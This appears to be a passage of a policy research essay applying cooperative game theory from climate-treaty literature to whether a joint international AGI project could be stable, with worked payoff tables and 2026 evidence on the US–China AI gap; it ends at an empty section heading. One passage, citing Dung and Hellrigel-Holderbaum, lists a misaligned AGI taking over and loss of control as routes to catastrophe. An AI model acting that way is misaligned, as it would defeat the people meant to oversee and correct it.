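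Even if a leader is honest about having nothing to fear, the formula may offer it too little in practice. With zero harm, the leader's share in the gamma-core can be anywhere from 50 to 58, and the formula gives it 50. The leader would be indifferent between joining and leaving, so any drawback of working with the others that the model omits, such as slower decisions or a greater risk of leaks, could lead it to leave. The followers gain 12 between them under the formula, and could give the leader 8 of that before they would do better as a pair.

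## Would the remaining states really act separately after a walkout?

The remaining states might act separately, but mainly as a threat. When one state leaves an agreement to slow down, the others usually do better at first by keeping the agreement without it, and a state considering leaving may expect them to. If that expectation is right, the state can benefit from leaving, and the gamma-core no longer shows that the agreement is stable. The gamma assumption, that the others would act separately, is easier to defend if they would break up for a while to bring the leaver back, even though this would leave them worse off in the meantime.

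### The free-rider's reason to leave

Many economists who study climate treaties use models that Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco published in 1993 and Scott Barrett in 1994. In these models, a country that leaves a treaty expects the remaining members to go on cutting emissions together, so it gets most of the benefit without paying its share of the cost. The models assume identical countries and usually predict that only two or three will join, according to a 2026 review by Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*.

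The models use two tests from work on price-fixing cartels to assess a coalition S. Wᵢ(S) is what state i gets when S forms and every state outside S acts alone.

- S is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving while the rest carried on: Wᵢ(S) ≥ Wᵢ(S without i) for every member i.
- S is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining: Wᵢ(S) ≥ Wᵢ(S with i) for every state i outside it.

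Unlike the core, these tests cover only moves by one state at a time. They can also apply to a coalition of any size, while the core is about whether the grand coalition can last.

Transfers between members may stabilize a coalition that fails the internal test. State i's free-rider payoff is Wᵢ(S without i). If the total payoff of S is at least the sum of its members' free-rider payoffs, the members can divide it so that no state wants to leave on its own. Economists call such a coalition potentially internally stable.

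### A third follower makes the difference

If a third follower, C, identical to A and B, joins the three-state race from the last section, each unit of total pace causes 7 units of harm: 1 to the leader and 2 to each follower.

| | Leader | Each follower | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace in disagreement | 9 | 6 | 27 |
| Payoff in disagreement | 22.5 | −24 | −49.5 |
| Efficient pace | 3 | 1 | 6 |
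| Payoff without transfers | 19.5 | −4.5 | 6 |
| Payoff with Chander–Tulkens transfers | 30.4 | −8.1 | 6 |

If the leader leaves but the three followers go on cooperating, each follower takes account of the harm to all three, which is 6 per unit, and runs at a pace of 2. The leader goes back to 9, so the total pace is 15, and the leader gets 49.5 − 15 = 34.5. If one follower leaves instead, the leader slows to 5 and the other two followers to 3 each. The leaver runs at 6, so the total pace is 17, and the leaver gets 30 − 34 = −4.

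| Who leaves | Worth if the others split up | Worth if the others stay together | Receives with transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The leader | 22.5 | 34.5 | 30.4 |
| One follower | −24 | −4 | −8.1 |
| The leader and one follower | 1 | 13 | 22.3 |
| Two followers | −44 | −32 | −16.3 |
| The leader and two followers | −8.5 | −8.5 | 14.1 |
| Three followers | −48 | −48 | −24.4 |

If the remaining states act separately after a walkout (the gamma assumption), the transfers give every coalition more than it could get by leaving. If the remaining states stay together, the transfers still satisfy every pair and every group of three, but no single state. No other transfers would work either, because the four states would need 34.5 − 4 − 4 − 4 = 22.5 in total to match their free-rider payoffs, and they make only 6. The core is therefore empty.

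With three states, the free-rider payoffs were 32.5 for the leader and −6 for each follower. They add up to 20.5, just under the 21.5 that the three states make together, so a division such as (33, −5.75, −5.75) is stable under either assumption. A larger agreement slows the race more, which makes free-riding more attractive.

The four-state core can be non-empty even if the states have some doubt that a walkout would lead to a break-up. Suppose each state thinks that, if it leaves, the others will all stay together with probability p and otherwise split up completely. The amounts that the four states each expect to make by leaving alone then add up to −49.5 + 72p. This total is no more than 6, and the core is non-empty, as long as p is at most about 77%.

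### Breaking up to bring the leaver back

Chander and Tulkens first defended the gamma assumption as pessimism and later argued that a break-up could also be rational. In *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (2006), they accept that the others may tolerate a leaver whose role is small. But if the leaver has a lot of emissions to cut or contributes a lot to the costs, they think it makes more sense for the others to threaten to break up.

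Chander (2007), in *The gamma-core and coalition formation*, assumes that states are farsighted, meaning that they care about where a series of moves will end, and that they can merge as well as split. He argues that, under these assumptions, the remaining states have a reason to break up after a departure, and that the grand coalition of all states is the only stable outcome.

Chander's example uses the three identical countries from the climate game. After country 3 leaves, the other two get 3 each if they stay together and 0 if they split up, so they should stay together if they consider only the next step. But if splitting up leads all three back to full cooperation, they end up with 8 each. Chander points out that rival theories reach a different conclusion because they exclude this path. Carraro and Siniscalco's countries look only at immediate payoffs, while in a model by Debraj Ray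 and Rajiv Vohra coalitions can split but never merge again.

We can check whether it would be worth doing in the four-state race by treating the payoffs as yearly amounts and assuming that a returning state accepts the old transfers.

| Who has left | Yearly cost to the others of breaking up | Yearly gain to the others if it comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader | 24 | 23.6 |
| One follower | 17 | 22.6 |

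Both columns are relative to what happens if the remaining states carry on together without the one that left. If the leader has left, the followers lose slightly more in each year of break-up than they gain in each year of renewed agreement, so they should break up only if they expect the new agreement to last longer than the standoff. If a follower has left, the new agreement would need to last only three-quarters as long as the standoff to justify breaking up.

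The threat to act separately after a walkout is weaker here against the leader than against a follower, although the leader has more to slow down. This is because the followers suffer most of the harm from the race, so they gain a lot by cooperating with one another even when the leader is outside. They would lose all of that gain by splitting up.

The standoff also hurts the leader, which gets 7.9 a year less than it would by coming back. If the followers eventually give in, the leader gains only 4.1 a year compared with the agreement. A leader that believes the followers will hold out therefore shouldn't leave, but the followers have difficulty convincing it that they will.

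### What if they can regroup?

After the others split up, they can regroup without the state that left. In the four-state race, regrouping would take each follower from −24 to −16. If the leader foresees this, it can leave and wait for the others to regroup.

The economist Eric Maskin studied this problem with three players, a, b and c, who make 24 together. The pairs ab, ac and bc make 12, 13 and 14. A player outside a pair gets 9, and if nobody cooperates everyone gets 0. If the remaining players act separately after a walkout, as the gamma-core assumes, an equal split satisfies everyone, because each player gets 8 instead of 0 and any pair gets 16, which is more than it could make by leaving. But if the other two stay together when one player leaves, the one who leaves gets 9. No split can then satisfy all three, because giving each of them 9 would take 27 and they only make 24.

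Suppose the players bargain in order and can commit to staying out of a coalition. Player a would give c at most 4 to form a pair, because a can get 9 by staying out. Player b can offer c slightly more than 4 and still keep almost 10. So b and c form a pair, and player a free-rides. The three make 23 in total, 1 less than they could have.

Maskin also noted that without such commitments the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each player waits for the other two to cooperate. Chander builds on this in his 2010 paper, where the players decide in each period whether to form a coalition and play again if none forms. He argues that if the gamma-core is non-empty, the two players who remain after one leaves will refuse to cooperate with each other, and the grand coalition will form.

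This shows that the threat can still hold when the remaining states can regroup, but I don't think it has to. In the three-country climate game, suppose country 3 always stays out and the other two always form a pair immediately. Country 3 gets 9, more than the 8 it would get by joining. If either of the others held out for a period, it would get 0 instead of 3 and then face the same choice again. No country gains by changing only its own behaviour, so free-riding can also last. Which pattern emerges depends on what the countries expect of one another.

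Grabisch and colleagues describe a middle position, which Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis proposed in 2006. A state thinking of leaving should work out who else would then want to leave, rather than assume that the others will all stay or all go. In the four-state race, this favours the free-rider. If C leaves, the leader, A and B get −8.5 in total. Their free-rider payoffs add up to −9.5, so they can divide the total in a way that keeps all three in. If the leader leaves, each follower gets −16 whether it stays with the other two or leaves them, so the group is only just stable.

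Chander and Myrna Wooders extend the gamma-core to games in which players move over time. In *Subgame Perfect Cooperation in an Extensive Game* (Wooders and Chander 2010), they require an agreement to hold up at later points in the game as well as at the start, and they find that such agreements exist in a model of global warming with quadratic payoffs. They develop this idea into the "subgame-perfect core" in *Subgame-perfect cooperation in an extensive game* (Chander and Wooders 2020). Their extension covers states that might leave later, but in the 2010 model a coalition that leaves still faces the others as separate players.

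### Six regions and 63 coalitions

In *Simulating coalitionally stable burden sharing agreements for the climate change problem*, Eyckmans and Tulkens (2003) introduced a numerical climate model, the CLIMNEG World Simulation, and found that a version of the Chander–Tulkens transfers puts full cooperation in the gamma-core. In *Efficiency vs. stability of climate coalitions*, Bréchet, Gérard and Tulkens (2010) compared the two kinds of stability in an updated version of the model.

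The model covers the years 2000 to 2300 and has six regions: the US, Japan, the European Union (its 15 members before 2004), China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world. They can form 63 coalitions, counting single regions. Bréchet and colleagues calculated what the members of each coalition would get if they cooperated and every other region acted alone.

Without transfers, 18 of the 63 coalitions would do better by leaving the full agreement. China would lose $92 billion by cooperating, and the rest-of-the-world region would lose $219 billion (in 1990 dollars, discounted over the whole period). With transfers, mostly from the US and the European Union, no coalition would gain by leaving, but some would lose very little. The five regions other than the former Soviet Union would together be only $47 billion, or about 0.01%, better off in the full agreement than in a coalition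 of their own.

The results are very different under the internal and external tests. Without transfers, only the pair of the US and the European Union passes both. The next table shows how many coalitions are potentially internally stable, meaning that transfers could give every member its free-rider payoff. The figures for the original model come from *Climate Coalitions* (Bréchet, Gérard and Tulkens, 2007).

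| Regions in the coalition | Number of coalitions | Pass in the original model | Pass in the updated model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only group of five that passes excludes the European Union. In the model, Europe suffers a lot from climate change, so a coalition that includes it makes deeper and more expensive emissions cuts.

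Larger gains from cooperation don't necessarily make coalitions more stable. When Bréchet and colleagues made damage rise more steeply with temperature, the gain from full cooperation tripled. The full agreement with transfers stayed in the gamma-core, but six coalitions stopped being potentially internally stable.

These simulations show that the contrast between the two notions isn't limited to simple models with identical countries. They can't establish which notion is right, because each is based on an assumption about how the remaining states react to a departure.

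### Satisfying both tests

Tulkens later tried to reconcile the two approaches by looking for divisions that are in the gamma-core and also give every state at least its free-rider payoff. Such a division can exist only if the free-rider payoffs add up to no more than v(N). The three-state race meets this condition, since the payoffs add up to 20.5 and v(N) is 21.5. The four-state race doesn't, since they add up to 22.5 and v(N) is 6.

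Tulkens also claims that whenever the condition holds, some division passes both tests. This is true with three states, but it can fail with five. Here is an example, with all payoffs measured as gains over disagreement:

- Only state D develops AI. The race does it no harm, and slowing down by x units costs it x²/2.
- Each unit of pace does 7 of harm to state V and 1 to each of three small states.

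A coalition that includes D slows D by a number of units equal to the total harm that one unit does to the coalition's members. All five states together slow D by 10 and gain 100 − 50 = 50. If one small state leaves and the others carry on, D slows by 9 and the leaver gains 9. If V leaves, D slows by 3 and V gains 21. D gains nothing by leaving. The free-rider payoffs add up to 9 + 9 + 9 + 21 + 0 = 48, so the joint gain of 50 is enough to give every state its free-rider payoff.

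But D and V could leave as a pair and gain 49 − 24.5 = 24.5, and only 23 is left for them after the three small states receive 9 each. No division can therefore satisfy everyone, even though the project produces enough to give every state its free-rider payoff.

### A price for leaving

Grabisch and colleagues also model how a coalition forms as countries join or leave one at a time. The more a country would gain by moving, the more likely it is to move next. A country that leaves expects the remaining members to stay together. In their main example, pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4.

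If there is no penalty for leaving, the process always ends with two of the three vulnerable countries in a pact and everyone else outside. If the penalty is at least 1.424, no country wants to leave the full coalition. Country 4 would gain 1.424 by leaving, before the penalty, because it gets 4.5 outside and about 3.08 inside before any sharing of the gains. If the penalty is between 0.889 and 1.424, country 4 would still leave, but the other three would stay together.

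An exit cost can keep a full coalition together without making it likely to form. Even with an exit cost of 1.424, the process ends in a pair about 81% of the time, because a third vulnerable country has no reason to join an existing pair. It reaches full cooperation only when country 4 moves first, which happens about 19% of the time. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries should prefer the paths to full cooperation, because they can share the total so that the vulnerable countries gain and country 4 loses nothing.

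Country 4 resembles a leader that doesn't fear the race, but it also has the least productive economy of the four, so it is only loosely comparable to a leading AI state. In the four-state race, an exit cost of about 4.1 for every state would restore the core even if each state expected the others to stay together after a walkout.

### Would followers keep an AGI project going?

Whether the remaining states would act separately depends first on what they had left. If the leader had supplied most of the chips and researchers and took them with it, the others might have little to continue with, and the gamma assumption would be roughly right. If they still had working data centres, trained staff and a copy of the latest model, they would lose something valuable by breaking up. In MacAskill's plan, the other democracies form a bloc before they bargain with the US, which would make it easier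 for them to continue together after a walkout.

Whether the remaining states would stay together also depends on the project's purpose. If it exists mainly to slow a dangerous race, the leader benefits when the followers carry on without it, so they have some reason to threaten to stop. If they would be building a rival system, carrying on hurts the leader. In the rivalry game, A and B gain 15 by staying together and the leader loses 15, so they can punish the leader without having to make a costly threat. The gamma assumption is therefore least plausible in a commercial or military rivalry, where replacing it with the stay-together assumption makes agreement easier.

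Followers also have no reason to split up to put pressure on the leader if it can't be brought back, for instance because it expects to have AGI before a standoff could hurt it. They may still split up if the leader offers one of them a separate deal.

A treaty could be written to lapse if the leader left. Chander mentions the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which can't come into force without all the current and potential nuclear powers. But the followers could still sign a new treaty among themselves. Chander also asked whether the other countries would abandon the Kyoto Protocol after the US refused to take part. They didn't, and it came into force without the US in February 2005.

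## Does a joint AGI project meet the conditions of the climate result?

An agreement to hold back risky AI development comes fairly close to meeting the conditions behind the climate result, but an agreement to share a finished AGI doesn't, mainly because states could use the system against one another. One treaty can cover both, as in MacAskill's plan, where members stop frontier training outside the project and own shares in what the project builds.

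Restraint in AGI development works much like a cut in emissions. If one state slows down, every state becomes a little safer, and nobody can keep outsiders from benefiting. But the owner of a finished AGI system can refuse others access, and may also gain power over states that don't have one.

The leader's power over other states threatens the core, but refusing them access doesn't by itself. Suppose the leader builds a system worth 80 to itself, and each of two followers would gain 10 from using it, at no extra cost. The followers can make nothing without it. Any division that gives each follower between 0 and 10, and the leader the rest of the 100, is in the core.

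| Condition | Sharing restraint | Sharing capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All states value payments alike | Plausible for lost income | Doubtful for control and security |
| Diminishing returns to each state's own activity | Doubtful if AI speeds up AI research | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Harm depends on the total and reaches everyone | Roughly true of losing control of AI | False if states choose their victims |
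| The grand coalition can do whatever its parts can | True if members keep their own programmes | Can fail if everyone has to work in one project |
| Agreements bind | Only if members can detect and punish cheating | Weak for promises about later control |

### Can money make up for what a state gives up?

The Chander–Tulkens transfers work because a payment is worth as much to the state that receives it as to the state that makes it. If the leader loses only income by slowing down, a payment can replace it. But the leader may also lose its lead, and it may think no payment makes up for that.

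In the three-state race, the leader needs at least 2 units of compensation to accept the efficient pace, and the followers would pay at most 15. If the leader values a unit of their money at less than 2/15 of a unit of its own lost output, even the most they would pay is too little for it to accept that pace. The states could still agree on a smaller slowdown.

Followers may have similar reservations. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Money leaves recipients the most freedom, but it may not satisfy states that want a say in how AI develops. Sharing chips and expertise would suit those states better, but it would also spread a technology with military uses. Access to finished systems can make a state dependent on the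 provider, which could use that dependence as leverage.

If states can't trade control for money, the core is still defined, but a joint AGI project may not be able to use the kind of payments that keep states in the climate agreement.

### What if returns don't diminish?

AI development may not have the diminishing returns that the climate model assumes, because better AI can speed up the research that produces the next system. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, which removes the diminishing returns to deploying more AGI.

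The proof for linear harm works without diminishing returns, as long as each state and coalition has a best pace. Limits on chips and electricity would normally ensure that. Members of a coalition still slow down when they take account of the harm they do to one another, and outsiders still have no reason to change pace.

Increasing returns can cause trouble if harm is also nonlinear. Suppose each of three states can build one AGI project, worth 10 if complete and nothing if unfinished. One project harms nobody, two would harm each state by 12, and three by 30. Once one project exists, no other state wants to start a second, because it would gain 10 but suffer 12 of harm.

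All three states together can make 10 with one project, but any pair or single state can also make 10 if it starts first. If every group expects to start first, the core is empty, because giving each pair 10 would already take a total of 15. If every group expects others to start before it, leaving is worth nothing and any division of the 10 is stable. The gamma assumption doesn't decide between these cases, because it specifies only that the outsiders act separately.

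### Does the harm reach everyone?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Three would threaten nearly every state, including the one that built the system: a misaligned AGI takes over, a series of disruptions ends in collapse, or people gradually hand over power to AI systems. The other two have intended victims. A state or group could use AGI to dominate the world, or a state could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.

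Even the harms that reach everyone may not depend on the total amount of development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only if its safety techniques can handle the most capable system it has developed. One careless developer near the frontier could then pose more risk than several careful ones behind it.

The core can remain non-empty under this change too. Suppose that in the three-state race only the fastest state's pace causes harm, at the same rate per unit as before. Without an agreement, the leader runs at 9 and the followers at 8. The best joint plan holds all three to 7 and yields 73.5.

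| Coalition | Worth on its own | Receives under (42, 15.75, 15.75) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 40.5 | 42 |
| One follower | 14 | 15.75 |
| Leader and one follower | At most 56.25 | 57.75 |
| Two followers | 28 | 31.5 |

No coalition would do better by leaving. What matters more is whether a group of states can direct the harm at somebody else.

### Throwing garbage into someone else's yard

Shapley and Shubik (1969), in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*, used a garbage game to show what can happen when players choose whom to harm. As Abe (2020) describes it in *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads*, each player has a bag of garbage and can dump it in anyone's yard. Members of a coalition dump their bags on the outsiders, and the outsiders dump theirs on the coalition.

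If three players each have one bag and each bag does 1 unit of harm, a coalition of one or two players is worth minus the number of outsiders. The grand coalition has no outsiders to dump on, so it has to keep all three bags and is worth −3.

| Coalition | Worth |
| --- | --- |
| One player | −2 |
| Two players | −1 |
| All three | −3 |

However the players divide the −3, the three pairs' shares add up to −6, so at least one pair gets −2 or less. It could get −1 by leaving and dumping both its bags on the third player, so the core is empty. (With only two players, each is worth −1 alone and they are worth −2 together, so (−1, −1) is in the core.)

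This result doesn't depend on whether the outsiders stay together, because the pairs alone are enough to empty the core, and when a pair leaves, only one player remains.

Payments keep the climate agreement together but help to break this one up. Abe studies a version without payments, in which a group leaves only if every member is sure to gain. If the bags are equal, everyone keeping their own garbage is a stable outcome. A pair that left would receive one bag between them, and whoever got it would be no better off than before. With payments, the pair could split the harm, so each would bear only half a bag's worth and both would gain.

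Stability in Abe's version doesn't protect the weak. If the three players have 3, 12 and 15 units of garbage, an arrangement where everyone keeps their own isn't stable, because the two larger players have little to fear from the smallest. In one stable arrangement, both larger players dump their garbage on the smallest, which ends up with 27 units.

### How far does the comparison with AGI go?

A group of states with AGI could use it for cyberattacks, economic pressure or military threats against a state outside the group. If so, the garbage game describes a real problem. An agreement that protects everyone requires each pair of states to give up what it could gain at the third state's expense.

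But the players in the garbage game can't get rid of any garbage. The total harm is 3 whatever they do, so an agreement can't reduce it. States can choose not to build or use a coercive system, and then nobody suffers from it.

Suppose each of three states has one harmful use of AI and would lose 0.6 units by giving it up. Each use does 1 unit of harm in total. If all three give theirs up, the total loss falls from 3 to 1.8. The next table compares harm that a state can aim at one victim with harm that falls equally on all three states, including the one that causes it.

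| Coalition | Share if all three give it up | Worth if harm is aimed | Worth if harm is spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state | −0.6 | −2 at worst | −1 |
| Two states | −1.2 | −1 | −1.87 |
| All three | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

If the harm is spread, the equal division is in the core. A pair of states that left the agreement would still give up its own two uses, because they would harm the pair more than they benefit it, and the pair would also be harmed by the third state's use. If the harm is aimed, a pair that leaves gives up nothing and receives one attack. The core is then empty, even though the agreement would save the three states 1.2 in total.

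If a state lost 0.5 or less by giving up a harmful use, the equal division would satisfy every pair, even with aimed harm. If it lost between 0.5 and 1, an agreement would be worth having but no division would be stable. Good defences would also help, since a pair gains nothing by leaving to attack a state that can block the attack. Clare and colleagues suggest sharing defensive AI applications, such as those for cybersecurity, and expect this to be less risky than some other kinds of sharing.

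The garbage game also gives every player an equal ability to retaliate. A leading AI state might be able to hurt the others without suffering much in return, which would strengthen its position and make a pact against it less attractive. The garbage game is also played only once. Jørgensen (2010), in *A dynamic game of waste management*, models three neighbouring regions that dump waste on one another over a fixed period, and finds that they can sustain an agreement in the core under some conditions. Aimed harm can therefore empty the core, but it doesn't always do so.

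### Can more members make a project worth less?

In the climate model, the grand coalition can do at least as well as its parts because its members can always do what they would have done separately. An agreement on restraint usually has this property too, but a single joint laboratory may not.

MacAskill concedes in his Forethought plan that leaks could be harder to prevent with more members. Suppose each founder holds a complete copy of the model and has an independent 5% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 14% with three founders and 37% with nine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that states can already steal models from the leading companies, whose security they rate two or three on a five-level scale.

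If the project split the encrypted model among its founders as MacAskill proposes, two-thirds of them would be needed to unlock it. With nine founders, a thief would need parts from six. If leaks were independent, the yearly chance of losing that many would be about one in a million, but they may not be. The project would also still have to decrypt the model to use it, unless it found a way to run it encrypted. The same rule that adds security also makes urgent decisions harder, because any four founders could keep the model locked.

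These losses can empty the core of the easy game. Suppose each follower that joins the leader reduces the project's value by 5 through expected losses from leaks and by 3 through slower decisions, while the followers' own project has neither loss.

| | Before the costs | After the costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader alone | 80 | 80 |
| The two followers | 6 | 6 |
| Total if they work apart | 86 | 86 |
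| All three in one project | 100 | 84 |

The leader needs 80 and the followers need 6, but the project now produces only 84. No division of that total can satisfy them all, so they would be right to stay apart. The core remains non-empty as long as each follower reduces the project's total by no more than 7.

A looser agreement could avoid the problem. If the treaty let the leader run its own project while the followers ran theirs, the three states would make 86 again, and a division such as (80, 3, 3) would be stable. They would have little reason to sign such a treaty, but they could use it to agree on safety rules that don't require shared laboratories.

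Paying outsiders can also be costly, and the plan sets aside 10% of the equity for them. Suppose the three states in the easy game gave away 10 of their 100, but a breakaway group could keep everything it made. The core would then be empty. The leader and either follower could make 88 without the other follower, so neither follower could get more than 2 of the remaining 90, and together they need 6. If the three states gave away 9 instead, there would be exactly one stable division, with 85 for the leader and 3 for each follower.

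MacAskill expects outsiders that benefit from the project to have less reason to steal its models or race against it. He also thinks pooling resources could give the project a longer lead than the US would have alone. Including other states lowers the project's value only if the drawbacks outweigh these gains, and nobody has measured either.

### Will the members keep their promises?

In the three-state race, each state would gain by cheating. If the leader secretly went back to its old pace of 9 while the followers kept to the agreement, it would produce 12 more and suffer 4 more in harm, for a net gain of 8. Losing its transfer of 5.4 wouldn't deter it. A follower that cheated alone would gain 4.5.

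The members therefore need a way to detect cheating and a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call these verification and enforcement. They think enforcing an AGI agreement might require strong responses even to small violations, and they find few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions.

Climate agreements have the same weakness, but countries can usually see what is happening and adjust. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, points out that countries make climate policy through many small, reversible decisions over decades. In the most pessimistic accounts of AGI, there is only one round of decisions, because whoever builds it first stays ahead. Other states may also be unable to see how close a rival is to AGI or whether its system is safe.

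If members can't rely on the agreement, the core is no longer the right test, because a division that would satisfy every coalition if carried out can still be one that each state plans to cheat on. Sharing capability adds a timing problem, because a leader can promise its partners a say over AGI before AGI exists and have less reason to keep the promise afterwards.

### Would the winner stay dominant?

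What the winner of a race would gain partly determines how much of the danger all states share and how much threatens particular states. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest, and says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. Many supporters of racing expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world.

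Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would be enough for a state to dominate its rivals. If AI improves gradually, the state may need to be far ahead before it can dominate a rival, and the rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centres before then. A sudden acceleration in AI research might create a large enough lead, but it would also make it more likely that humans lose control, in which case no state would dominate.

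They express the dispute as a game between two states:

| Outcome | Supporters of racing | With the risks of a race | With doubts about dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In the last version, a state gains nothing by racing while the other holds back. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but suppose for illustration that they are sums of money. If each state could race in secret while the other held back, the two would need 8 in total to stay in the agreement in the first two versions, but the agreement gives them only 6. In the last version they would need 6, so (3, 3) would be barely stable. If leaving always led both states to race, the core would be non-empty in all three versions.

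Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that AGI could make growth speed up as an economy gets larger. A country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could then outgrow the rest of the world without fighting it. The US now produces about a quarter, and the essay argues that a lead in AI could plausibly take it past half. The main obstacle is that other countries would copy its technology. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad.

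A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagrees about the copying, arguing that once AIs have replaced human researchers, no human would know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and the others didn't attack it or cut off its trade. The objection to relying on past leaks is reasonable, but it assumes that the AIs wouldn't leak secrets and that the leader could protect its data centres.

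Sytsma uses 4,000 simulations of a leading bloc and a follower to study when a lead would last. In about a fifth, the gap eventually closed. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap kept growing, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the wide ranges from which Sytsma drew the model's inputs. The model also leaves out misalignment and loss of control, which are central to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case. The more useful result is that 96% of the hundredfold gaps involved AI progress that sped up further progress, so that a larger technological lead grew faster. The other 4% came almost entirely from leaders that invested their extra income in more hardware.

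If a lead does last, the states are competing for a prize that one can take from the others, and this changes the core. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that no bloc ever forms.

The same thing can happen with three states that produce 40%, 35% and 25% of world output. If any group with more than half of output can eventually take everything, any two states can leave the third with nothing, and the core is empty. If the leader's share rises to 51%, it can win alone. The core is then no longer empty, but its only division gives the leader everything, so the followers have no reason to join.

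Forethought says a bloc might hold together anyway if its members share an ideology such as democracy, or use AI to make commitments they can't break. A single country has a government that can stop its regions from splitting off.

A government deciding whether to join a project has to act on its beliefs about the prize. *Why AGI is not like climate change* notes that claims about a winner's dominance can drive a race even if they are false. It also suggests that going alone becomes less attractive to a state if it thinks racing would probably make it lose control of its own AGI. Convincing evidence of that danger could therefore lower the value of the leader's solo option without any payment from the followers.

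## How strong is the leading state's solo option in late 2026?

The US could probably build AGI without a joint project, although it relies on chips and machines that other countries make. The other democracies would find it much harder to build AGI without the US. Whether a stable agreement exists also depends on how much cooperation would lower the risk of catastrophe, and there is very little evidence on that.

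### What makes up the solo option

The games so far treated v(L) as a single number. To compare it with evidence, we can break it into parts:

v(L) = q × [w × G + (1 − w) × F] − c

- G is what the leader gains if it builds AGI first, and F is what it gains if another state does.
- w is the chance that the leader is first.
- q is the chance that neither a catastrophe nor sabotage ruins the result. A ruined result counts as zero.
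- c is the cost.

Suppose G is 120, F is 20, w is 90%, q is 80% and c is 8. The leader can expect 0.8 × (108 + 2) − 8 = 80 by going alone, as in the easy game. The next table shows two ways partners might help. The numbers are illustrative, and the prize and the cost stay the same throughout.

| | Chance of being first | Chance of avoiding ruin | Total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The leader alone | 90% | 80% | 80 |
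| Partners make victory certain | 100% | 80% | 88 |
| Partners make AGI safer | 90% | 95% | 96.5 |

A leader this far ahead gains little from help with winning. Certain victory adds only 8, while cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5% adds 16.5. If the leader also lost 100 in a catastrophe, its solo option would drop to 60, and the safer project would be worth 31.5 more than going alone, not counting the followers' losses.

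This gain disappears if the leader can make AGI safer by itself. A state with a long lead could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. If that raised its chance of avoiding ruin to 90%, its solo project would be worth 91. A joint project worth 96.5 would then leave only 5.5 for the followers, who need 6 if they can get that much as a pair.

### How far ahead is the US?

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index has come from the US, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

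The US lead looked smaller in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it was much worse at hacking than the best US models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models completed 28.5.

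In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance between US and Chinese AI at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is Chinese state media, but its figure doesn't necessarily conflict with a lag of several months, since a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

More recent news suggests that the gap may widen. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because US companies have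 become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

People disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the developers call it one factor among several. If Washington is right, US companies could lengthen their lead considerably by guarding their models better.

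These figures support a high value for w, but they are weaker evidence about G. If a rival can match the leader's AGI seven months later, being first may not be worth much more than being second, unless the leader can secure a lasting advantage in that time.

They also show that the closest competitor is China, which isn't among MacAskill's nine founders. A project without China could pool the democracies' resources, but it wouldn't end the race most likely to make the US hurry. If most of the reduction in risk requires Chinese restraint, the safer project in the table is one that China has joined, or that has at least persuaded China to hold back.

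### Chips and money

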